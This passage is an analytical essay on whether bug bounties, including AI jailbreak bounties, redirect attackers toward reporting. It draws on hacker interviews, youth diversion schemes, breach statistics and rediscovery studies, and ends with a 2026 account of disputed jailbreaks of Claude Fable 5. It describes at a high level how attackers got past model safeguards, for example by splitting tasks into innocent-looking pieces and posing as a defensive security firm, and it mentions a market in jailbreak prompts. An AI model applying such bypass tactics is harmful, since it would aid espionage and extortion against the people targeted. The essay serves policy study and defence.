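For *Vulnerability Discovery for All* (2023), Fulton, Katcher and colleagues interviewed 16 people from marginalised groups, including women, ethnic minorities and transgender people, about how they came to look for software flaws. At least seven had never taken part in a bounty. The researchers asked for career histories and did not rank motives, so their figures cannot be compared with those in the table.

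Seven participants said the subject drew them in. Only one named money; she had found she could make $2,000 or $3,000 in a weekend. Five said they were put off by not knowing whether a company would acknowledge a flaw. One of them joined a bounty whose organizers offered him a payment and then withdrew it, calling his finding "informational".

Some had started with activities that bordered on illegal. One wrote cheats for video games in middle school. Another explored her school's shared network drives with a friend and found things that probably should not have been open to pupils. Six said they had not known enough about the field as a career, and one could imagine getting in only by hacking a big company and hoping it offered her a job. For people like these, learning that lawful work exists may matter more than the size of the reward.

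*Why do young people start and continue with ethical hacking?* draws on interviews with 15 hackers who began before they were 18. They described an early interest in computing, a wish to make systems more secure and a belief that reporting flaws was a moral duty. All 15 became ethical hackers, so their answers cannot show what separates them from teenagers with the same interests who broke the law.

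### People who attack language models

Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of people who try to make language models fail (*Summon a Demon and Bind it*, 2023). They used grounded theory, which means they built a theory from the interviews instead of testing one they already held. They concluded that the activity is "limit-seeking", non-malicious and manual, and that it depends heavily on teamwork and an "alchemist mindset".

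Besides money, then, these people largely want to find out where a model's limits lie. Someone who keeps rewording questions to the library chatbot to see when it will name the murderer may have no use for the answer. A bounty can appeal to such a person by offering a difficult target, as Anthropic's does with its newest safeguards. Their reliance on teamwork is harder to accommodate, because people who enjoy swapping discoveries may prefer a public forum to a confidential programme.

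The study offers little evidence on whether a bounty would change anyone's behaviour. It appeared in November 2023, nine months before Anthropic began inviting people to its first jailbreak bounty, so its interviewees had not yet had the choice of joining it. Inie and colleagues also include the absence of malice in their definition, which excludes anyone who jailbreaks a model to use the forbidden answers. The definition therefore cannot be used to estimate how many such people there are.

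### Whether hunters have sold or exploited flaws

None of these interview studies was designed to test diversion directly, by asking people what they did with the flaws they never reported and whether a bounty would have changed their minds. The 54 factors that Akgul and colleagues asked about do not include the price a flaw would fetch elsewhere or the gain from exploiting it. The studies therefore provide no sound estimate of how many finders sell, exploit or withhold flaws.

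Adding a question to the same surveys would not be enough. Suppose 1,000 people find flaws, of whom 900 report them and 100 sell them to criminals. Researchers who contact only people with a public report will reach none of the 100, however many messages they send. They might reach someone who reports some flaws and sells others, but that person has good reason to hide the sales.

One established way to get more honest answers is to let chance protect the respondent. Each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession. If the true share of people who have sold a flaw is s, the expected share of "yes" answers is

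0.5 + 0.5s

If 55% of respondents say "yes", the estimate of s is 10%. This method makes respondents less afraid to confess, but it does not bring committed criminals into the sample.

People's accounts of what they would have done are hard to rely on. Bug bounty hunters who want higher rewards have a reason to say that better pay would keep them from crime, and convicted hackers who want security jobs have a reason to say that an earlier job offer would have done the same for them. They may be sincere, but a researcher would need to compare their answers with what such people do when they are offered higher rewards or jobs.

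### Cyber Choices

Police schemes for young offenders come closer to that comparison, because they deal with people who have broken the law or seem likely to. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) coordinates one called Cyber Choices, and police cyber teams deliver it. The NCA's *Cyber Choices* says the scheme teaches people what the law forbids and promotes legal ways to use their skills. A senior NCA official says many young people commit computer crimes without realising it.

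The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) evaluates the scheme, which it calls by its internal name. Analysts took 1,041 people police had referred between December 2017 and April 2025 and checked the national police database for offences proven against them after referral, up to September 2025.

| Offence and group | People | Proven reoffenders | Rate | NCA's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
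| Computer misuse, everyone | 1,041 | 6 | 0.58% | 1.14% |
| Any crime, everyone | 1,041 | 144 | 13.8% | 29.4% |
| Any crime, under 18 | 842 | 127 | 15.1% | 32.9% |
| Any crime, adults | 199 | 17 | 8.5% | 25.8% |

These rates are low, but the NCA makes no causal claim, and its benchmarks are too different from the group to support one. The 1.14% comes from a survey in which teenagers in the general population admitted to persistent cyber offending. The 0.58% counts only people whose offences the authorities detected and proved. If, hypothetically, they caught one reoffender in 20, the six proven cases would suggest that about 120 people, or more than 11% of the group, had returned to computer crime. The NCA accepts that many computer offences go undetected.

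With only six cases, the difference between the computer misuse rate and the benchmark could also be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.3% to 1.3%, which includes the benchmark.

The figures for all crime are based on more cases, and the gap is large. But the benchmarks come from the Ministry of Justice's statistics on known offenders, whereas the NCA started counting from a police referral. Teenagers whose teacher or parent had worried about them would probably reoffend at a low rate without any help. The NCA did not adjust for such differences. It also followed some people for nearly eight years and others for only five months, and for some early referrals it assumed that the police had delivered the requested intervention.

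Payment could matter more to some offenders than to others. Of 15 people with an earlier record of fraud by false representation, six (40%) committed another crime, compared with 13.4% of everyone else. The group is small, however, and the new offences could have been of any kind. The NCA suggests a separate track for people who offend for money, with supervised ways to earn it legally, while those who offend out of curiosity continue on the existing one. Bounties might belong in the new track.

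A quarter of the whole group were under 14. Few of them could have got into a vetted AI programme.

### Hack_Right

The Dutch scheme Hack_Right offers more practical work. Police and prosecutors created it for young people facing their first computer crime case, as an alternative or an addition to ordinary punishment. Participants go to an organisation, often a security company, where they reflect on the offence, learn about ethical hacking and complete technical assignments.

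*An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* (Schiks, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2024) evaluated the scheme through documents and interviews. The 28 interviews were with the scheme's developers, its participants, and the people who ran it or referred offenders to it, according to The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right*. At that point, 14 pilots were complete.

The evaluation assessed whether the scheme's plan made sense and whether staff carried it out, so it cannot show whether participants committed fewer crimes than they otherwise would have. Fourteen pilots would be too few to show this anyway. If each had one participant and none reoffended, a true reoffending rate as high as 19% would still be compatible with the result.

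Computer Weekly reports that young people must meet strict criteria to enter the placement. Those who qualify may already be the most willing to change, so a low reoffending rate would not prove that the placement had changed them. As with jailbreak bounties, choosing among eligible applicants by lottery would make a fairer test.

### Adverts aimed at would-be buyers

The strongest evidence that a message can turn people away from computer crime concerns people who buy attacks from illegal "booter" services, rather than hackers. For a few tens of dollars a month, these services carry out denial-of-service attacks, flooding a chosen target with internet traffic until it stops working. The buyer needs almost no skill. Computer Weekly describes an 18-year-old who disrupted the Dutch tax authority and several banks with such a service, which he had bought online.

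Professional Security reports that the NCA bought Google adverts from late December 2017 to June 2018, targeting young men in the UK who searched for booters. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined this campaign alongside arrests, sentences and the closure of booter websites. The researchers used the booters' own usage figures and five years of measurements from decoy computers that recorded attacks. They used a regression model to test whether the number of attacks changed after each police action.

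Researchers linked the adverts to a lasting reduction in attacks. Arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, and sentences had no widespread effect, according to Glasgow City of Science and Innovation. Warning people while they were looking for a booter apparently reduced attacks more than punishing others did.

The researchers measured attacks rather than people, so they could not tell whether a young man who saw an advert gave up, took up something lawful or bought a different kind of attack that the decoys did not record. Other events in the same months might also explain part of the change. The result is still better evidence than a survey, because it does not depend on people's accounts of their own behaviour.

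The evidence supports deterrence more than redirection. A bounty offers nothing to someone who wants to buy an attack, because they have no weakness to report. The people who run booters are more like the hunters a bounty might attract. Collier and colleagues describe those who manage the servers as having mid-level technical skills and doing tedious, low-status work. *Taking Down Booters*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that after a later wave of police takedowns, some operators gave up and looked for other income, but others tried to restore their services. Attacks recovered within about six weeks.

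AI developers could try something similar to the adverts, since they can see many attempted jailbreaks as they happen. When a filter blocks a request, the service could show a short warning and a link for reporting weaknesses. The developer could show this message to a random half of blocked accounts, then compare how many people in each half tried again on its own service and how many sent a report.

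## Whether breaches and attacks fall

The most direct way to test whether bug bounties reduce attacks is to count breaches. *Does the Outsider Help?*, a study of conventional data breaches, reports that adopting a bounty increases the number of breaches a company suffers, except at highly risk-averse companies, which have fewer after adoption.

### A study that found more breaches

According to the study's abstract, the bounty caused the increase, and bounties attract malicious hackers as well as benevolent ones. The abstract does not include the sample, the statistical method, the size of the increase or how the researchers measured risk aversion, so the result is a reason to take the side effects of bounties seriously but weak evidence that they outweigh the benefits.

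One rival explanation is that companies expecting trouble are more likely to adopt bounties. For example, Starbucks started its bounty only after a fiasco with its app, according to *The Curious Case of Hacker Bug Bounties* (2018) by Matthew Honea, a cybersecurity director at the insurance software company Guidewire. Sridhar and Ng relied on the same tendency in their statistical method. They used a database of major public breaches because such breaches could push more companies to adopt bounties.

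Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies are frequent targets, with a 20% chance of a breach each year, and the other 900 have a 2% chance. Half of the frequent targets adopt a bounty, but only 5% of the others do. If bounties have no effect, about 11% of the companies with a bounty will suffer a breach each year, compared with 3% of those without. Even if a bounty halved the risk, companies with one would suffer breaches almost twice as often as those without.

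Comparing each company before and after it adopted a bounty would account for permanent differences of this kind, but not for a threat that grew at about the same time. Timing can also make bounties look more effective than they are, because a company that adopts one after an unusually bad year will probably have a better year afterward even without the bounty.

A bounty may also help a company notice breaches it would otherwise have missed. Suppose a company suffers ten intrusions a year and discovers three. A bounty cuts intrusions to eight, but the reports prompt staff to search their records, and they discover five of the eight. Recorded breaches rise although the real number has fallen. Participants can also add to the count, because, as *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* mentions, a company may have to report a breach under European data protection law if a bounty participant accidentally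 obtains customer data.

Both explanations could also account for the better result at risk-averse companies. Such companies may adopt bounties as a precaution rather than in response to a threat, and they probably watched their systems closely already, so a bounty would reveal few extra breaches. But bounties could also work better at cautious companies because they may fix reported flaws quickly, while a careless company may invite strangers to probe its systems and then leave the flaws open. Researchers could reduce the detection problem by counting only breaches that come to light without the company's help, such as those exposed when criminals offer stolen databases for sale.

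### Evidence of fewer breaches

Zhou and Hui give figures more favourable to bounties. They compared major breaches in 2019 with those during the COVID-19 outbreak, when many organisations switched to working from home. Breaches fell from nine to eight at companies with bounties and rose from 71 to 97 at companies without them. The counts come mainly from Have I Been Pwned, a public database of breaches, with additions from Wikipedia.

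The companies with bounties had eight breaches, 35% fewer than the roughly 12 they would have had if their breaches had grown as fast as those at other companies. These numbers are small, and treating the breaches as independent events gives a 95% confidence interval from 76% fewer than expected to 77% more. Zhou and Hui did not adjust for company size or industry. Many companies with bounties are technology companies, which may have found the switch to home working easier than most.

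Honea used Guidewire's own risk data to compare companies and concluded that those with a bounty or a disclosure policy tend to have lower risk than their peers. He gives no figures and does not explain the method. Companies with good security may be more willing to let strangers test it, which would produce the same pattern even if bounties had no effect.

None of this evidence contradicts *Does the Outsider Help?* strongly enough to settle the question. The available breach counts do not establish whether bounties raise or lower the number of breaches at conventional companies, and they provide no evidence about AI systems in particular.

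### How often people find the same flaw

Another approach is to examine records of individual flaws. A report can prevent an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw. Some researchers have argued that companies should not look for flaws to patch, because a patch draws attackers' attention to something they might never have found. That argument works only if two people very rarely find the same flaw. The security writer Bruce Schneier took the opposite view, suggesting that when one person finds a flaw, someone else soon will or recently has.

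Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, measured how often people rediscovered the same flaws in Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of the code for Google's Chrome browser. They collected 21,422 security reports made between September 2008 and February 2021. Chromium's staff mark a report as a duplicate if the flaw is already on file, and link it to the original report. The researchers used these links to find that people had rediscovered around 10% of the flaws.

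Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, extended the data to September 2022 and added 6,066 reports about Firefox, Mozilla's browser. They counted a duplicate as a rediscovery only if it came from a different person. They also separated public releases from development versions, which mostly testers use.

| | Flaws found at least twice | Outside reporters | Average days to fix |
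|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, public releases | 8.6% | 1,297 | 81 |
| Chromium, development versions | 4.3% | 198 | 12 |
| Firefox, public releases | 9.3% | 413 | 74 |
| Firefox, development versions | 12.4% | 285 | 103 |

People rediscovered flaws in Chromium's public releases twice as often as flaws in its development versions. But the public releases had more than six times as many outside reporters, who had more than six times as long to find each flaw before a fix. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in public releases are harder to find, because testers catch many of the easy ones during development.

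Rediscovery is most likely soon after the original report. Sivagnanam and colleagues estimated the chance that someone would rediscover a Chromium flaw on day t, if Google had not yet released a fix, as roughly

2.032 × t^(−1.058) percent

The chance that someone else finds a flaw is about 2% on the first day and 0.2% on the tenth. The total reaches about 5% by day 8, when engineers had fixed half of the flaws, and about 8% by day 55, when half of the fixes had reached users. More than half of the 55-day risk therefore comes in the first eight days. A very fast fix avoids much of it, but a flaw that nobody else finds in the first weeks may stay hidden for a long time.

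These figures show that rediscovery is common enough to matter, but they count only people who reported a flaw, which attackers rarely do. Attackers may have different skills or look in different places, and some of the second finders may have been the companies' own staff or automated tools. On the other hand, the figures leave out anyone who found a flaw and didn't report it, and more people would have found the same flaws if the companies had never fixed them.

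Anthropic and OpenAI could calculate a similar rate for jailbreaks by counting how often two participants in a bounty independently submit the same method. They would have to decide when two prompts count as the same method, which is harder than telling whether two people found the same fault in a line of code.

### Whether outsiders find the flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit very few of the flaws that people report. Sivagnanam and colleagues searched the comments on Chromium reports for phrases such as "exploited in the wild" and found 170 flaws that attackers had exploited. Outsiders had reported 92 of them (54%).

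That overlap does not mean that 92 reports arrived before attacks began. Some reports in Chromium's records describe flaws that attackers were already using. An outsider who reports such an attack helps to end it but does not prevent it. To separate these reports from earlier warnings, the researchers would need the date of the first attack on each flaw.

Atefi and colleagues later had more Chromium reports to search but found only 37 exploited flaws. They found 18 in Firefox. They started from CISA's public list of exploited flaws and then searched the comments for related terms. The new method may have excluded doubtful cases, but they do not explain why the total fell so much. Attackers therefore exploited about 0.95% of Chromium flaws by the 2021 count and 0.17% by the 2023 count.

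The 2023 study also compared the exploited flaws with those that outsiders reported. All 37 exploited Chromium flaws affected public releases, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws had the highest severity rating, compared with 26% of outsiders' reports. Outsiders seldom reported flaws in XPConnect, the most frequently exploited component of Firefox.

Exploited flaws and outsiders' reports overlapped more by type of flaw. Errors in how a program handles its memory were the most commonly exploited type in both browsers. They were also the most common type in outsiders' reports on Firefox and the second most common in those on Chromium. However, there were so few exploited flaws that a handful of cases could change these comparisons. The 2021 study found no significant difference in severity between exploited Chromium flaws and outsiders' reports,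 but the 2023 study found one.

Atefi and colleagues recommend paying outsiders to focus on the types of flaw that attackers use. They also want more outsiders to test development versions. Attackers mostly exploit public releases, but a flaw that testers catch in development never reaches the public.

A bounty also has to find flaws that the company's own staff would miss. In both browsers, outsiders and staff reported significantly different types of flaws. Outsiders found more flaws in Chromium's user interface, while staff concentrated more on memory errors. This supports using a bounty alongside internal testing, but finding different flaws only helps against attackers if the attackers would have found them too.

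### Estimating the harm averted

Sivagnanam and colleagues argue that a report is valuable only if an attacker would have discovered the flaw before the company did. This reasoning leads to a simple formula. For one flaw, the expected harm averted is the loss from an attack, L, multiplied by p, the chance that an attacker would have found and used the flaw before the company fixed it without the report. For N similar reports, the total is

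harm averted = N × p × L

The value of p depends on how fast attackers and staff find flaws. If attackers would find a flaw at an average rate a and staff at a rate b, and a report leads to an immediate fix, then

p = a / (a + b)

Suppose attackers would take ten years on average to find a flaw and staff would take two and a half. The rates are 0.1 and 0.4 a year, so p is 20%. If the company doubles its own testing, p falls to about 11%. Each outside report is therefore worth less to a company that already tests well. A slow fix also reduces the benefit, because an attacker may find the flaw before the company fixes it.

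Figures from conventional programmes show how much the answer depends on p. Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* used data from late 2018 and early 2019 to estimate that an average HackerOne programme receives 156 valid reports a year, about 13 of them critical, and pays out about $84,000. Honea cites an average cost of $3.62 million for a data breach. The table combines these figures with three possible values of p, counting only the 13 critical flaws.

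| Assumed value of p | Source of the assumption | Attacks averted a year | Loss averted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | Exploited share of Chromium flaws, 2023 count | 0.02 | About $81,000 |
| 0.95% | Exploited share of Chromium flaws, 2021 count | 0.12 | About $450,000 |
| 8.6% | Rediscovery rate in Chromium's public releases, as if every second finder were an attacker | 1.1 | About $4.1 million |

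The programme recovers the cost of its rewards if p is above 0.18%, or about one critical flaw in 560. At the lowest value of p in the table, the programme roughly breaks even, and at the highest it averts losses worth almost 50 times what it pays out. The calculation leaves out the cost of sorting reports, which could turn the break-even case into a loss.

None of the three values is a proper estimate of p for another company. The exploited shares leave out attacks that a report prevented, which lowers them, but include flaws that attackers used before anyone reported them, which raises them. The rediscovery rate is probably too high because most second finders were not attackers. Many critical flaws would also cause much less damage than an average breach.

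The formula covers only flaws that people report. In a HackerOne survey cited by Sridhar and Ng, nearly a quarter of 1,698 top researchers had withheld a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal liability. A company that publishes a policy may therefore receive more reports without paying for them.

For jailbreaks, the formula needs another term because an attacker whose method stops working can often reword it or switch to another model. If s is the share of attackers with an equally good alternative, the harm prevented is N × p × (1 − s) × L. Suppose a company receives ten jailbreak reports, attackers would have found half of the methods, and 90% of those attackers have an alternative. The reports then prevent 0.5 attacks, the same number as ten software flaw reports with p at 5% and no alternatives. Reporting a jailbreak may therefore be no more valuable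 than reporting a software flaw, even if the jailbreak is much easier to rediscover.

If the person reporting a flaw would certainly have used it in an attack, p is 1. Diverting that person averts as much expected harm as about 12 ordinary reports if p is 8.6% for ordinary reports, or about 580 if it is 0.17%. A programme could therefore justify its cost by diverting very few attackers, provided that some of the people who attack AI systems are willing to report flaws instead.

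### Who attacks AI systems

Bounties are least likely to win over state-backed attackers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group, which Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese government, that used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The group got past the model's safeguards partly by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests. A government that wants another country's secrets has no reason to give up its methods for a reward, even the $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak.

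States can still benefit from methods that other people publish. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google reported that government-backed groups had tried publicly available jailbreaks on its Gemini models without success. A bounty cannot recruit these groups, but it could leave them fewer methods to copy if it leads people to report methods privately instead of publishing them.

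Organised and professional criminals often have no weakness to report. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. He mainly needed a capable model and a way to keep it from refusing his requests. Closing his account and detecting similar behaviour would do more to stop him than offering him a few thousand dollars for a jailbreak.

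Opportunists are a more mixed group. The same report describes someone in Britain who apparently relied on Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. A person like this may be young or uncertain enough to choose lawful work instead, but could not collect a bounty without the skill to find a flaw. A warning, training or a supervised job might be more suitable. A bounty is much more likely to attract an opportunist who stumbles on a serious flaw in an AI product, especially one who knows no criminals who would buy it.

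Young people who break into systems out of curiosity may be even easier to divert to lawful research. Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned and often receives stolen data, says in *Fixing data breaches part 4 bug bounties* that many of these breaches were the work of curious young people rather than criminals looking for profit. His experience is not a representative sample, since a professional who plans to sell stolen data quietly has no reason to send it to him. But it suggests that some real breaches come from people who might have been satisfied with recognition, a modest reward or a lawful target.

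Hobbyists who jailbreak models for fun, like the people Inie and colleagues interviewed, are probably the easiest group to recruit, but most do little harm directly. Paying them can still prevent attacks if they would otherwise post a working method where criminals could find it.

Nobody can work out the relative size of these groups from developers' misuse reports, because developers choose serious or instructive cases and can describe only the users they caught. The cases above also date from 2025, and models have since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which may have attracted different attackers. The attacks that developers' own AI agents carried out in 2026, such as the one on Hugging Face, had no human attacker to redirect.

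### The criminal trade in jailbreaks

Criminals trade in jailbreaks, but they often sell them as part of a service. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 malicious services built on language models and offered in underground markets. The services ran on eight models, and the researchers found 182 prompts for getting past the safeguards of public models. Some sellers jailbroke commercial models, while others used models that had no safeguards.

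It is harder for a bounty to compete when a seller earns a steady income from a jailbroken model. Suppose 50 customers each pay him $20 a month for access. He earns $1,000 a month, so he would not close the service for a single payment of $500 to $1,000 from 0DIN. He could also report the prompt, collect the reward and continue selling access with a different prompt. The seller's figures are invented for illustration.

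The same arrangement can make a report from someone else more useful. If all 50 customers depend on one prompt, a researcher who finds and reports it can interrupt the service for all of them. The interruption will be short if the seller has another prompt ready, and blocking the prompt won't affect a service that runs on a downloaded model without safeguards.

Some sellers offer access to other people's accounts, so they do not need a new jailbreak for every customer. In February 2025, Microsoft named several members of a network that had used stolen customer credentials to access AI services, altered what the services could do and resold the access. The network also told buyers how to make illicit images, including sexual images of celebrities. A bounty might pay for a flaw that exposes credentials or lets someone disable a safeguard, but it offers nothing to a buyer who only wants the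 images. Protecting credentials and closing accounts are more direct responses.

### The missing before-and-after data

To test whether a bounty reduces attacks on AI systems, a developer would need to count confirmed attacks before and after launching it. The developer would have to use the same detection methods throughout, or it could mistake better monitoring for a rise in attacks. It would also need to adjust for the number of users, since a product that doubles its audience may attract more attacks regardless of its bounty.

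A comparison group would help separate the effect of the bounty from other changes. OpenAI's March 2026 safety programme covered prompt injections that hijack agents but excluded jailbreaks, so jailbreaks could serve as the comparison. In an invented example, successful prompt injections fall from 40 a month to 30 after the launch, while successful jailbreaks rise from 50 to 60. If prompt injections would otherwise have grown by the same 20%, there would have been 48 a month, so the bounty may have prevented 18. The comparison would mislead if attackers had moved from prompt injections to jailbreaks. A developer with several similar products could get stronger evidence by launching the bounty for them at different times, in a random order.

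Counts of attacks would still not distinguish diversion from pre-emption. To tell them apart, the developer would need to match reports to attacks that used the same weakness, record which came first, and check whether its own testers had already found the weakness. It would also need evidence of what the reporters had done before, such as attempts to misuse the product from the same accounts.

No AI developer appears to have published data on whether these programmes reduce breaches or attacks. Even for conventional software, Wang and colleagues measured reports to Google rather than attacks on it. The bounty figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have released do not measure malicious use outside the programmes.

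Outside researchers could collect some of the missing data with decoys, as Collier and colleagues did for denial-of-service attacks. They could set up AI assistants that read web pages and incoming email but hold no real data, then count how often these assistants encounter planted instructions. If they ran the decoys before and after several bounties opened, they could look for changes in attempted attacks without depending on the developers' figures.

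## Cases in which redirection worked or failed

Without figures on attacks before and after a bounty, individual cases are the best evidence of whether redirection works. Someone who finds a weakness might not report it because it is out of scope, the pay is poor, the company seems untrustworthy or slow, or the law makes reporting risky.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe to release to the public because classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

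Anthropic reported at launch that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Other outside testers had not found one either, although the UK AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief first attempt. If every hour of testing is equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, 1,000 hours without a success is compatible with a rate of one every 333 hours. Once the model was public, 1,000 users spending an hour each could match the bounty's testing time.

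Less than 48 hours after the launch, the anonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed the safeguards, according to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including explosives, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with what appeared to be the model's hidden instructions.

Anthropic denied that Pliny had really jailbroken Fable 5. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a spokesperson said that Pliny had overcome only the model's own refusals and that the separate classifiers still worked. The company added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general, publicly available information.

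Anthropic and Pliny were partly disagreeing about what counts as a jailbreak. Under a broad definition, any input that produces a forbidden answer counts, even if the same information is available in a library. Anthropic counted only answers that give meaningful help with something very dangerous. It had an obvious interest in this narrower definition two days after a launch, and SecurityWeek reports no independent test of Pliny's examples. Even if the examples were genuine, they would not necessarily contradict the bounty's result, which concerned only universal jailbreaks.

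Companies can lose a source of vulnerability reports by ignoring private warnings. Pliny began publishing jailbreaks after several companies did this, according to Infobae, which cites Time magazine. Pliny now runs an online community of more than 20,000 people who develop jailbreaks together, and has received money from the investor Marc Andreessen. A confidential bounty would have to compete with both the audience and the money. Pliny has also helped OpenAI strengthen its safeguards, but that cooperation did not end the publishing.

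### The report that took the model offline

In the same week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were also testing Fable 5. They found a way to get information from it that could help with a cyberattack, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon.

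Other accounts suggest the contact was less accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon called officials specifically to share its report, and that at least five other companies also called. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security. It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered its finding or was answering a request.

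The next day, government officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down but did not explain the threat, according to a source at the company. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

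Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the controls to Amazon's report and does not mention Pliny. Amazon's and Pliny's findings also differed in content.

| | Pliny's claim | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Public posts on X | Private reports to Anthropic and US officials |
| What the model produced | Answers on several dangerous subjects, according to Pliny | A list of software flaws, with code that exploited one of them |
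| Anthropic's assessment | Did not get past the classifiers | A minor bypass that gave access to routine defensive work |
| Result | A public dispute | Export controls and a new classifier |

The bypasses were probably separate, although Anthropic's post does not compare them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports this reading, since the company understood that someone had shared one potential jailbreak with the government.

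Nolan also cites a Semafor report that US officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it. If the suspicion was correct, Amazon's report came too late to prevent the first attack but could still have helped to stop later ones.

### Whether the bypass was dangerous

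Anthropic tested weaker models on the same material. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the code that exploited one of the flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Other security experts made a similar argument in an open letter.

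A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that CAISI and the National Security Agency had judged Anthropic's first repairs inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and the new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a gap that needs fixing. But each comes from a party with a reason to defend its conduct.

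If Anthropic's tests are right, blocking the bypass prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used almost any other recent model for the same work. But the tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated, and a more determined person might have used the same bypass to get something that weaker models could not provide.

### The return of Fable 5

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 20 days after Jassy's call. The model was offline for most of that time, so nobody could use the bypass on it, but the defenders and businesses that relied on the model also lost access.

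Private reporting worked in this case. Amazon found a weakness and told Anthropic, which fixed it. But the case isn't evidence that reporting diverts people from malicious exploitation, since nothing suggests that Amazon would otherwise have attacked anyone or sold the method. Amazon also didn't need a bounty, because it already had staff to do the testing, a large investment to protect and direct access to Anthropic.

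The shutdown could make later reporting harder. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it might discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A company that fears losing its main product over a minor jailbreak also has more reason to dispute the finding or to keep the person who reported it quiet. People who report weaknesses now know that going to the federal government can get results if the company ignores them.

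Anthropic responded by proposing a common severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how much more can a user do with the jailbreak than with other available tools?
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack does it help with?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
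- **Discoverability:** how easily can other people find or obtain the method?

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the partners also want to agree on what counts as a universal jailbreak. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low for capability gain. Any method that Pliny's community had already published would score high for discoverability, even if it achieved little.

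An agreed scale could reassure finders that a company will not play down a serious report to save money or avoid embarrassment, but only if someone outside the company can check the score. Anthropic also opened the HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These changes address two possible reasons for not reporting, limited scope and slow responses, but they came three weeks after the launch.

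### Publishing in protest

Some people who find a weakness publish it out of anger at the company instead of reporting or selling it. In 2021 Abdelhamid Naceri, a security researcher, released working code for exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had not fixed. The flaw let an attacker who already had limited access to a computer gain more control over it. Naceri said he would not have released the code if Microsoft had not decided "to downgrade those bounties". Attackers used the flaw before a patch was available, according to *What happens when bug bounties don't work?* (Ben Dayan, 2022), an article published by a company that sells security software.

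Other researchers complained at about the same time. One said Microsoft had offered him $1,000 for a type of flaw that used to earn $10,000. Another said it had offered him $5,000 for a flaw in its Hyper-V software, when the official bounty was $250,000. Companies often advertise a maximum, so the second offer may have reflected a lower severity rating rather than a cut. Ben Dayan takes both complaints from Twitter and does not give Microsoft's side.

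Overall, Microsoft paid 341 researchers $13.6 million in the year to July 2021, or almost $40,000 each on average. But a large budget does not help if a researcher expects one sum and gets a fraction of it. Bug hunters in the survey by Akgul and colleagues ranked disappointing responses second among their complaints, and Naceri's case shows the harm one such response can cause.

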